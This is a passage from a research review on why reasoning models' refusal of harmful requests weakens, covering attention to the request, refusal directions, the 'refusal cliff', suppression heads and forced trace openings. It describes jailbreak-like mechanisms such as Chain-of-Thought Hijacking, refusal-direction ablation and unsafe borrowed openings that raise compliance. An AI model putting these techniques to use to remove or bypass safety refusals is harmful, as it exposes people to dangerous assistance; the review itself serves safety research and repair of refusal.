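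A reminder brings an instruction closer, but it also signals that the instruction is important, so a user who stated a constraint twice at the start might get some of the same benefit. In the illustrative head from earlier, a second copy of the request would raise the request's share of attention after 10,000 trace tokens from 21% to 35%, wherever the copy stood. If crowding-out were the only effect, a copy at the start would therefore help as much as a copy at the end. A larger gain at the end would suggest that attention scores decline with distance. Under either effect, a reminder should help more after a long trace than after a short one. The published averages do not separate these cases.

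Correct answers may have fallen because the repeated constraint takes attention from the problem, as the results of Qi and colleagues would suggest. The constraint may also interrupt the model when it is ready to answer, so that it uses its last steps for formatting.

Lei and colleagues tried a related remedy on mathematics, science and programming problems. They had models list the main conclusions of their trace, then added the list and the restated question to the end of the trace. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by an average of 1.65 points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 0.61 points for simply telling the models to keep thinking. The extra gain can't be attributed to the conclusions alone, because the added text also restated the question.

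A probability test on Qwen3-8B separates the effect of restating the question from the effect of listing insights. With a full reasoning trace of almost 17,000 tokens and a list of insights, the probability of the correct answer was 0.545. Restating the question raised it only to 0.557, perhaps because the trace already contained what the model needed from the question. Without a trace, adding the question to the list lowered the probability from 0.387 to 0.273, so restating the question can also do harm.

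### Heads that attend to an empty thinking span

One study, *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), measured attention in connection with refusal. It used the Qwen3 models, which let users turn thinking off. When thinking is off, the software places an empty thinking span (a pair of thinking markers with only blank lines between them) just before the answer. On a benchmark of 300 harmful requests, Qwen3-4B's compliance rate was 22.9% with thinking on and 15.4% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 23.1% and 7.6%.

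To look for the cause, Yan and colleagues built a probe for Qwen3-4B from the average difference between its activations on harmful requests it refused and on those it fulfilled. With thinking off, the two groups separated clearly in the later layers at the blank tokens inside the empty thinking span. With thinking on, the two groups' scores overlapped when averaged over the tokens of the trace.

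To identify the heads involved, they found which token each head attended to most when the model generated its first token. When thinking was on, one head in layer 10 attended most to the word that opens the assistant's turn, and when thinking was off, it attended most to a token in the empty span. Other heads showed the same shift, and the most influential ones were mostly in the lower layers.

Yan and colleagues ablated the heads with thinking off to test whether they contribute to refusal, since a shift in attention does not prove that they do. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer, because removing any set of heads can damage a model's activations. At the tokens of the empty span, the refusal score fell further when they removed the targeted heads than when they removed random ones, which is evidence that the targeted heads support the refusal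 signal at that point. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in refusal rates, but their graph shows probe scores. A count of the model's actual refusals after the ablation would have been stronger evidence.

A model can rely on blank tokens because a token's activation in a transformer can hold information from everything before it. A blank token after the request can therefore carry a summary of the request. The template markers that support refusal in chat models also come after the request. When thinking is off, such a summary comes immediately before the answer, but when thinking is on, the blank tokens are absent and the trace comes between the request and the answer.

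The result fits the attention-decay explanation only loosely. Yan and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking and did not vary trace length. They also measured attention at the first generated token, which is the first token of the trace when thinking is on. No earlier trace tokens exist at that point to draw attention away from the request, so crowding-out cannot explain the shift. It may reflect how the developers trained the two modes. The finding comes from one model with 4 billion parameters.

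### From task constraints to refusal

Most of this evidence concerns formatting rules and mathematics problems. It applies to refusal only under certain conditions, one of which is that the trace leaves out whatever made the request harmful. A page of algebra contains no sign of a ban on commas, so a model can follow the ban only by attending to the request. But harm usually depends on the subject of the request. If a user asks for help with a poison, almost every sentence of the trace will be about the poison, and a model can recognise the danger without attending to the original words. Refusal should therefore suffer less from lost attention than a formatting rule does.

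Loss of attention to the request can explain weaker refusal only if attention during or after the trace affects whether the model refuses. A formatting rule applies while the model writes the answer, so the model must attend to it then. But the decision to refuse may already be settled when the trace begins, in which case a later loss of attention to the request would not affect it.

For reduced attention to the request to explain weaker refusal, more attention to it must also favour refusal. A harmful request contains both words that signal danger and an instruction to help, and attention to the instruction might make the model more compliant. The results of Qi and colleagues show that more attention to part of a prompt can accompany worse performance. A useful measurement would separate the harmful words in a prompt from the benign ones, as some work on refusal does.

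Attention decay does not easily explain cases in which a model notes the harm in its trace and then complies. The model has clearly processed the harmful content, and its warning is closer to the answer than the request is. For the explanation to hold, the warning would also have to lose attention, or the heads that trigger refusal would have to respond to the user's words and not to the model's. Lei and colleagues found that scores for a model's own earlier statements decline with distance, which gives some support to the first possibility, though those statements were steps in mathematics.

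The test that worked for formatting rules could be applied to refusal by restating a harmful request at the end of a long trace and counting refusals, but none of these five studies did this. The available evidence on trace length counts against the idea that refusal weakens because the request receives less attention. As the trace grows from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the request's share of attention in the illustrative head would fall from 96% to 15%, yet Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that refusal hardly changed over that range in their fixed-budget experiments. Either the models' heads compensated for the extra text, or the trace carried the relevant information forward, or refusal did not depend on how much attention the request received.

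## Reading the refusal signal along the trace, and ablating attention heads

If refusal weakens during a long trace, the model's activations should change before its answer does. Two studies have looked for this change, and their results seem contradictory. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports gradual dilution, while Yin and colleagues report the sudden refusal cliff.

### A gradual decline in Qwen3-14B

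*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* first shows that refusal in a reasoning model depends on a direction in its activations. The researchers used the method of Arditi and colleagues to find this direction in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, at layer 25 and the fourth token from the end of the input. Ablating the direction raised the model's compliance rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests lowered the share the model answered from 94% to 1%.

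Refusal in Qwen3 models may involve more than one direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that the compliance rate of the smaller Qwen3-8B passed 50% only when at least three directions were ablated. The paper tried more than one way of extracting a single direction, so its disagreement with the Qwen3-14B result remains unexplained. If refusal is spread over several directions, the signal could fall along one of them and remain steady along the others.

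To measure the effect of length, the researchers had Qwen3-14B reason about a task unrelated to the request. They cut the reasoning off at six lengths from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens and measured the refusal component at the last token of the input. The reasoning must come before that token to affect the measurement, because a token's activation doesn't depend on later text. The component was close to zero in roughly the first 15 layers. It became pronounced in the late layers, where it fell with longer reasoning for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern.

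The researchers take the flat line for harmless requests as a sign that the decline is specific to safety, but harmless requests start with a low component and have little room to fall. In the two-number example that introduced the refusal direction, the average component was 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Suppose that after long unrelated reasoning, the last activation is an equal mixture of the request and harmless text with a component of 1.4. The harmful average drops to 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 3.9, and the harmless average stays at 1.4. In that case, the model would represent everything about each request more faintly, including its topic and wording, and not only the safety signal. Tracking a direction unrelated to safety over the same lengths would show whether this happens.

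The same paper links the decline to attention. With reasoning of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the researchers measured how much weight each head gave to the harmful words in the prompt (H) and divided it by the weight on the prompt text about the unrelated task (P):

ratio = Σ_{i in H} a_i / Σ_{j in P} a_j

The ratio fell as the reasoning grew, mostly in layers 15 to 35. The trace drawing attention away from the whole prompt can't explain this, because the softmax denominator cancels in a ratio of two weights. If extra tokens halved a head's weight on both parts of the prompt, from 6% and 3% to 3% and 1.5%, the ratio would stay at 2. The ratio falls only if the heads score the harmful words lower relative to the rest of the prompt. This might happen because the model is in the middle of another task, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of length.

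### Ablating the heads and restoring their attention

The researchers then tested whether the heads with a falling ratio matter for refusal. They computed the association between length and ratio for every head in layers 15 to 35 and selected the 60 heads with the strongest negative association. Ablating selected heads weakened the refusal component more than ablating the same number of random heads. Selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

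This is good evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but much weaker evidence that long reasoning lowers the signal by acting on them. Ablation removes everything a head contributes, after both short and long reasoning. Suppose the refusal component is 10 after short reasoning and 6 after long reasoning, and ablating the heads lowers the short-reasoning value to 5. If length acts through these heads, ablating them also removes its effect, so the long-reasoning value would be about 5 too. If length acts elsewhere in the model, the long-reasoning value would be about 1. The paper reports that ablation weakens the signal, which would happen in either case.

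A more direct test would restore the heads' attention. Researchers could record how strongly the heads attend to the harmful words after short reasoning, impose the same relative weights after long reasoning, and see whether the refusal component and the refusals return. They would probably have to do this for many heads at once. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), which covers chat models from several families, intervening on one head at a time never brought back an explicit refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, intervening on all of a layer's attention also had no effect on behaviour, which changed only when the full layer's activations were replaced. So a failure to restore refusal this way would not be enough to rule out the heads as a cause.

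### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues measured the refusal signal at every token instead of one. They trained their probe on harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had refused, and on harmless requests from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, with helpful answers. They counted a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in its first 32 tokens. For each example, they gave the model the request, the trace and the marker tokens that close the trace, and took the last layer's activation at the final token.

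They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace, and rescaled positions to run from 0 to 100 so they could compare traces of different lengths. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's score climbed gradually, plateaued near that of well-aligned models from the same family, and then dropped abruptly at the closing markers. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the drop was much larger in the deeper layers. Yin and colleagues conclude that an intention to refuse is present throughout the reasoning of such models and that something suppresses it just before the answer.

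Well-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. The final score largely reflects whether a model goes on to refuse or comply, because the probe was trained to separate refusals from helpful answers at exactly this position. The study's more informative finding is the high plateau before the final score.

The exceptions count against one version of the reasoning-training explanation. Yin and colleagues list Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking among models trained with RLVR. If that classification is right, RLVR does not always produce a cliff.

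Yin and colleagues also cut traces short, inserted the closing markers and made the model answer at once. With less reasoning, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. In *SafeChain*, the same two distilled models gave almost only safe responses when their trace was empty. A drop that happens within a few tokens can therefore still depend on the thousands of tokens before it. A longer trace may contain more text that points towards a helpful answer, and the model may draw on this text when it reaches the closing markers.

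### Tracing the drop to particular heads

The closing markers are the same in every trace, so they cannot explain why the refusal score drops on only some requests. The difference must come from earlier text, and attention heads carry information from that text to later positions. Yin and colleagues therefore measured how much each head contributes to the refusal score at the position of the cliff.

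Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the quantity that the probe computes before it applies σ splits into separate contributions, leaving aside some rescaling:

w · h + b = b + w · (token embedding) + Σ w · (output of each head) + Σ w · (output of each other component)

A head with a negative term pushes the model towards compliance, and a few such heads can produce a cliff. If the sum is 3, the refusal score is σ(3) = 0.95. Adding three heads that each contribute −2 lowers the sum to −3 and the score to 0.05. Yin and colleagues found that a small share of the heads, mostly in deeper layers, made the strongly negative contributions, and they named these refusal suppression heads. Their method counts only what a head adds directly. It misses heads that work by changing what later layers do, and it leaves out the other components, as they acknowledge.

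Yin and colleagues tested the heads by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating 3% of the model's heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 784 heads, so 3% is about 24, and without any intervention the model complied with 31.2% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but they didn't generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

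This is stronger causal evidence than the ablation in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, where removing heads further weakened the refusal signal. Here, removing the supposed cause of the failure restored refusal, and the researchers checked the model's answers as well as an internal score. A model that had gradually lost its refusal during the trace should not recover it so easily.

Ablating the heads could reduce harmful answers by damaging the model so that it writes nonsense, and a comparison with random heads would help to rule this out. The heads may also push the model towards answering every request, including harmless ones. If so, they contribute to helpfulness in general, and removing them should make the model refuse harmless requests too. An ablation that is active from the first token can also change the trace as well as the answer. Ablating the heads only at the closing markers,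 with the trace held fixed, would show more clearly whether the suppression happens there.

### Repairing the models with 700 examples

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training data. For each example in a safety training set of about 40,000, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score. An example with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 would get 0.7. They fine-tuned the two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest differences. The table gives compliance rates on JailbreakBench after training on this selection and on larger ones.

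| Training examples | Number | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Selected by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Selected by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Largest drop in refusal score | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The 700 examples cost the models a point or less of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

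Such a quick recovery suggests that the models already recognised harmful requests and only had to learn to act on that recognition. It is weaker evidence that using the cliff to choose the training examples mattered, because 700 examples chosen in another way might have worked equally well. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tested the same two models after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples that predates the cliff study. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who wrote *Beyond a Single Direction*.) The compliance rate on StrongReject fell from 37.3% to 0.3% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 0.2% in the Qwen model. Part of this drop came from indiscriminate refusal. On XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, the error rate rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 41.6% in the Qwen model. Before crediting the recovery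 to the cliff, we would want to see 700 random examples from the same 40,000 do worse.

### Does the plateau measure refusal or harm?

The conclusion that refusal is suppressed at the end depends on whether the plateau measures refusal, and the probe's training data don't establish that it does. All the refusals in the data were replies to harmful requests, and all the other examples were replies to harmless ones. Because the data included no harmful requests that the model had fulfilled, the probe could not learn to distinguish recognising harm from preparing to refuse.

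A simplified probe shows the problem. Let one input be 1 when the model has recognised harm and 0 otherwise, and let a second input be 1 when the model is going to refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w₁ · harm + w₂ · refuse − 3)

In the training data, the two inputs are always both 1 or both 0. Any weights that add up to 6 fit equally well, giving 0.95 for the refused requests and 0.05 for the harmless ones. The probes disagree only about a request that the model has recognised as harmful and is going to fulfil:

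| Weight on harm (w₁) | Weight on refusal (w₂) | Score when the model recognises harm but will comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.95 |

High accuracy on held-out examples of the same two kinds does not distinguish these probes. A plateau near 0.95 could mean that the model is going to refuse, or that it represents the request as harmful without any plan to refuse. On the second reading, the score drops at the end of the trace because the choice between refusing and answering first becomes visible at the closing markers, not because the model has lost an earlier plan to refuse.

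How much this matters depends on how separate harm and refusal are inside the model. Zhao and colleagues found the two directions nearly unrelated in Llama 2. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that where both directions could be estimated, their similarity was 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest value the measurement allowed. If the directions are that close, even a probe with better training data might struggle to separate them.

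*HARC* (2026) offers some support for Yin and colleagues' interpretation. It found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. The cliff probe uses the last layer, where it has the best chance of detecting refusal itself. Late divergence would also fit the finding that the cliff is larger in deeper layers, since recognition of harm could persist in the middle layers after refusal has disappeared from the later ones.

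A separate problem is that the probe was trained on closing markers, but the plateau consists of its scores at ordinary words. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared similar positions in four open models. Activations varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the template token just before the model's reply, but along more than 33 at ordinary words in the three models with a reported comparison. A probe trained on activations that vary along fewer dimensions may respond unpredictably to activations that vary along more.

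In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the last token of the prompt in three chat models, then applied them to earlier tokens. When he used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest, many of which mention dangerous subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, these prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998, compared with only 0.229 at the last token. So a harmless prompt can also produce a high score followed by a low one. The comparison isn't exact, because a plateau is a sustained level rather than a single peak, and Doda examined prompts rather than reasoning traces. Yin and colleagues also compared their plateau with scores on ordinary prompts, but a harder test would use harmless requests on dangerous subjects, whose traces would discuss those subjects at length.

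These doubts don't apply to the low score at the end of the trace, because the probe was trained at that position. The request was harmful and still scored low there, so the probe cannot be detecting harm alone at that position. It is uncertain whether the model intended to refuse earlier in the trace. Training a probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some fulfilled, would address this directly. In other reasoning models, Ri and colleagues grouped traces by their actual outcome and found that the groups were easy to separate at the start and end of the trace but not in the middle.

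### Concern without refusal in a medical study

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, distinguished concern from refusal by translating a model's activations into words. They used a verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations well enough for a third model to reconstruct them from the description. They applied it to Gemma-3-27B, a chat model that writes no reasoning trace, while it read and answered 20 harmless requests and 20 unsafe medical ones, such as a request to fabricate trial data. A judge model then labelled each token's description as neutral, concerned or refusing.

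Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and fulfilled six. While it was reading, descriptions of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and all six it later fulfilled, but for none of the harmless ones. Descriptions of refusal appeared for five of the 14 refused requests while Gemma was reading and for all 14 while it was answering. They appeared for none of the six fulfilled requests at either stage.

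In this experiment, the model detected the danger in requests that it then fulfilled, and its activations showed no sign of a refusal that was later suppressed. A probe trained on Yin and colleagues' data might have scored these six requests highly just because they were harmful.

The samples are very small. Six out of six is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 54%. The difference in early signs of refusal, five out of 14 against none out of six, has a p-value of 0.26, so the study can't show whether those signs predict the outcome. The separation was perfect during the answer, but by then the model was writing the refusal, so the descriptions may reflect the words on the page. Hauke and colleagues also warn that a verbaliser's descriptions may come from its own knowledge instead of the activations. The result makes the harm reading of the plateau plausible, but establishing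 it would require a test on reasoning models.

### Comparing gradual and sudden loss

The gradual decline and the cliff need not contradict each other, because the two studies examined different kinds of reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the model reasons about something other than the request and nothing in the added text recalls the harm, whereas in the cliff study it reasons about the request, so the harm keeps coming up. Both studies also derive their measures from contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. If those measures mainly track how strongly harm is present in the model's activations, we would expect a decline in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* and a plateau in the cliff study, and neither would be strong evidence about whether the model intends to refuse.

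*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* also takes one reading after the reasoning and compares reasoning of different lengths, whereas the cliff study follows the readings within a trace. If the refusal score in traces of 1,000, 10,000 and 47,000 tokens stayed at 0.9 until the closing markers and then fell to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, each trace would show a plateau and a sudden drop, but a graph of the final readings against length would show a gradual decline. The clipping experiment provides some evidence for this pattern, since the cliff was smaller after shorter reasoning.

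The plateau may hide a gradual decline. Because σ flattens out near 1, a steady fall in w · h + b from 8 to 4 during the trace would lower the refusal score only from 0.9997 to 0.98, which would look level on a graph from 0 to 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* plots the refusal component itself, which has no such ceiling. Plotting w · h + b for the cliff probe, without σ, would show whether the plateau is flat.

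These points reconcile the two graphs, but they don't show that one mechanism produces both. The gradual decline appeared in Qwen3-14B, and Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in the Qwen3-Thinking models. If Qwen3-14B resembles those models, it keeps its refusal signal to the end of a trace about the request and loses part of it after long reasoning about something else. Dilution would then be a real but narrow effect that could matter when the reasoning has moved far from the request. It would not explain why a distilled model reasons about a harmful request for a few hundred tokens and then fulfils it.

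Yang and colleagues found the sharp drop at yet another point, the first token of the trace. They measured refusal in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both also used in the cliff study, along directions taken from the matching chat models. Averaged over all layers, each model's reading stayed fairly close to its chat model's during the prompt, then fell at that first token. Across 100 harmful prompts, the gap between the reasoning model and the chat model widened there by 189% of their average reading for the Llama pair but by only 20% for the Qwen pair. The drop may partly reflect the token itself, because most traces, including many that end in a refusal, open with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright".

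To test whether this moment matters, Yang and colleagues added the refusal direction at the first token. The compliance rate on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in the Qwen model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama model. Like the ablation of heads at the other end of the trace, this result shows that the models can still refuse and that a small intervention is enough to make them do so. Neither experiment shows where the models ordinarily lose the refusal, because an intervention can work at a point where nothing had gone wrong.

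## Experiments that change the trace and the internal state separately

A request can influence a reasoning model's answer directly, when the model attends to it while writing the answer, or indirectly, through the trace that the request has already shaped. Ordinary measurements can't separate these two routes, because a transformer computes its activations from the text so far. The same model reading the same request and trace will have the same internal state every time. To find out whether a refusal depends on the written trace or the internal state, researchers have to either alter the activations while holding the trace fixed or replace the trace with one that the model would not have written.

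### How much of the outcome the trace settles

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi and colleagues first measured how much the answer varies once the trace is fixed. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks, and had four open models write five traces for each request and five answers for each trace. For this analysis they added 500 borderline requests, because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models, also scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a detailed and convincing harmful answer) without seeing the trace. It therefore graded its own answers, but its scores on a sample of 200 were close to those of GPT-4o-mini.

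Suppose that 10 of the 25 answers to a request comply fully and 15 refuse. The standard deviation of the 25 scores is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. If two of the five traces led to all ten harmful answers and the other three led only to refusals, the standard deviation within each trace is 0, and the trace determined the outcome. If every trace led to two harmful answers and three refusals, the standard deviation within each trace is still 0.49, and the choice of trace made no difference. The table gives the averages over all requests.

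| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the trace fixed cut the variation by about half in the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B.

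Some of this drop may be an artefact of sample size. A standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be lower than one computed from 25, especially when one outcome is rare. If the trace had no influence and each answer complied independently with a probability of 5%, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.18 for groups of 25 to 0.09 for groups of five. The halving in the distilled models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The fifteen-fold drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

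Single requests give firmer evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced five traces and ten answers from each. The average scores for the traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers from the same trace received the same score. If the trace had no influence and each answer had a 40% chance of complying, all five traces would show this agreement about once in 100 billion tries. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked this request because its outcome varied, but even with a few thousand requests to pick from, such a result would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

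Before the trace is fixed, the average standard deviations in the table run from 0.045 to 0.230, whereas a request whose answers split evenly between refusal and full compliance would have a standard deviation of 0.5. For many requests, then, the outcome must hardly depend on which trace the model writes. This fits the finding of Ri and colleagues that the outcome is largely predictable from the first token of the trace. The answer may still depend on the trace in those cases, because five traces that all contain arguments for refusal would lead to the same answer.

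### Where in the trace the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected 32 requests, cut the model's traces after each sentence, had the model continue from each cut ten times, and scored the resulting answers. If the average score after the first sentence is close to the average after the last, the first sentence has settled the outcome. With ten continuations, an average near 0.5 has a standard error of up to 0.16, so only large changes between sentences are informative.

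In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome on some requests was settled by the end of the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it changed more gradually over the trace. The early settling counts against dilution, attention decay and persona drift, because all three explanations require refusal to weaken as the trace gets longer. The gradual change is closer to what they predict, but it does not necessarily mean that refusal weakened, since a model that reasons through a safety policy may become more likely to refuse as the trace continues.

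Reblitz-Richardson also classes GPT-OSS-20B as a model whose deliberation can reverse a refusal, even when its internal state registers harm. That classification comes from a comparison of four models, and the paper's main causal test covered only one of them, OLMo-3-7B.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation might explain the contrast. A student model trained to imitate finished traces may learn to produce text that looks like deliberation without learning to let it change the outcome, whereas GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size and in how much safety training they received, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation.

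### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the first sentence of a trace causes the outcome or is only a sign of it. They forced R1-Distill-Llama-8B to start its trace with a sentence taken from its own traces, then let it continue 15 times. For a request about stealing personal information, they compared two openings that both restated the task. The opening that presented the task as something the model was trying to work out had an average score of 0.98, while the one that described it as a request somebody had made had an average of 0.00.

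The published results cover 23 openings for five requests, and most follow this pattern. Seven describe the task as another person's request. Each of these averaged 0.00 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and at most 0.07 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which received the same sentences. Eleven state the task as the model's own, and these averaged between 0.32 and 0.99 in the Llama model and between 0.51 and 1.00 in the Qwen model. The other five are mixed or vague and mostly led to refusal.

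One mixed opening doesn't fit the pattern: it commits the model to helping a user who wants a false political story, yet both models refused every time. A nearly identical opening for the same request, about needing to help "this person", averaged 0.32 and 0.60. So the models are sensitive to small differences in wording in ways that no simple rule explains.

Because the researchers imposed the opening sentence, it caused the outcome on these requests. The sentence is only a few dozen tokens long, so the effect did not depend on the length of the reasoning. Similarly, when Qi, Panda and colleagues gave base models the start of a refusal, the models continued refusing. DeepSeek-R1's traces may tend to end in refusal when they open by describing a user's request, and the distilled models may have learned this pattern. That would explain why the sentences had similar effects in both models,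 which share DeepSeek-R1 as their teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose the shared teacher as the reason but did not test the openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

The pattern also has some bearing on persona drift. A trace that mentions a user keeps the model in the role of an assistant answering someone, while a trace that treats the question as the model's own may not. But the two kinds of trace differ from the first sentence onward, so the model would have failed to take up the assistant role in the second kind rather than drifted away from it.

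### Openings borrowed from another model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They took the first 200 words of one model's trace on each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject and made other models continue it. The words came from either the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least safe of five distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or the 32-billion-parameter model, the safest. The table shows the percentage of safe final answers for those two models, so that the effect of the text can be compared with the effect of the model that continues it.

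| Model that continues the trace | First 200 words from the 1.5-billion model | First 200 words from the 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 35.1 | 74.4 |

Changing the opening moved the score by 38 or 39 points, and changing the model moved it by 22 or 23, so in this pair the first 200 words mattered more than which model wrote the rest. The larger model was no better than the smaller one at resisting a bad opening. Each model scored close to its usual 14.0 or 72.2 when it continued its own opening, so inserting text did not in itself disrupt either model.

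The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 91.7% from the safer opening, is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from the smallest model's rise from 14.0 to 51.1. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved only from 67.8 to 69.3. A sixth model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, normally scored 95.2 but fell to 84.4 when it continued the "safer" opening, which a less safe model had written. A borrowed opening moves a model's behaviour towards that of the model that wrote it, whether that makes it safer or less safe.

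Peng and colleagues trace the problem to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, which gives a model little practice in recovering from a bad start. Qi, Panda and colleagues identified the same gap in chat models. Peng and colleagues trained two distilled models to recover from misleading openings. In tests that began with an unsafe opening, these models were about 24% safer than those trained by other methods. Training can therefore reduce a model's dependence on the opening.

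Corrections to the trace also work best early. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), redirecting the first few reasoning steps sharply lowered the compliance rate. Redirecting more steps lowered it little further, because the later steps tended to stay safe without help. Phrases that didn't explicitly mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", did not bring the reasoning up to the paper's safety threshold. This makes it less likely that the word "Wait" alone produced the gains that *SafeChain* found with longer traces.

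### A word or a direction at the first token

*First Token Matters*, by Yang and colleagues, compares changing the text with changing the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at that token cut the compliance rate on StrongReject to 15.0% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 7.4% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Forcing the token to be a safety-related word, without editing the activations, cut it to 20.1% and 4.5%. Longer safety phrases, of up to eight tokens, gave rates between 15.7% and 27.8% in the Qwen model and between 3.5% and 10.5% in the Llama model, but the rates did not fall steadily as the phrases got longer.

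Each experiment starts by changing either the text or the hidden state, but soon changes both. A forced word immediately alters the activations at its position, and an added direction alters every word the model writes afterwards. The experiments therefore don't show that the text and the hidden state are equally powerful.

The same researchers trained a single artificial token, a learned vector in place of a word, to make the models safer, and found that its position mattered. Placed at the start of the trace, it lowered the compliance rate on StrongReject to 4.8% in the Qwen model and 2.2% in the Llama model. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt left the rates at 64.9% and 41.9%, higher than with no token. The token at the start of the trace also raised errors on XSTest by 24.0 points in the Qwen model and 6.4 points in the Llama model.

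### Removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal in chat models by ablating one direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on their four reasoning models. For each model, they extracted one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace. They contrasted requests the model refused with requests it fulfilled, all from the harmful and borderline set, so their directions are less likely than most to capture harm alone.

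All four models normally refused the 24 requests used to test the ablation. A complete loss of refusal would have given average scores near 1. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 0.89 with the direction from the trace but only 0.29 with the direction from the prompt. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 0.71 and 0.82 respectively, and the other two models scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

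The gap with chat models is narrower than these averages imply. When the researchers ablated the prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of its traces never finished, often because the model got stuck in a loop or wrote gibberish, and they scored each of these as 0. The average of 0.56 corresponds to roughly 0.94 among the traces that did finish, which means refusal was almost gone in those traces.

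The ablation also worked much better on a wider set of requests. On the 487 held-out test requests, ablating the direction from the trace lowered GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 60.0% to 7.5%. The remaining refusals were concentrated among the requests that every model refuses.

The ablation usually lowered reasoning models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% in relative terms. Chat models did not show this loss. The direction may carry information that reasoning models need for ordinary reasoning. A reasoning model also writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so a small disturbance at each token has more opportunity to build up.

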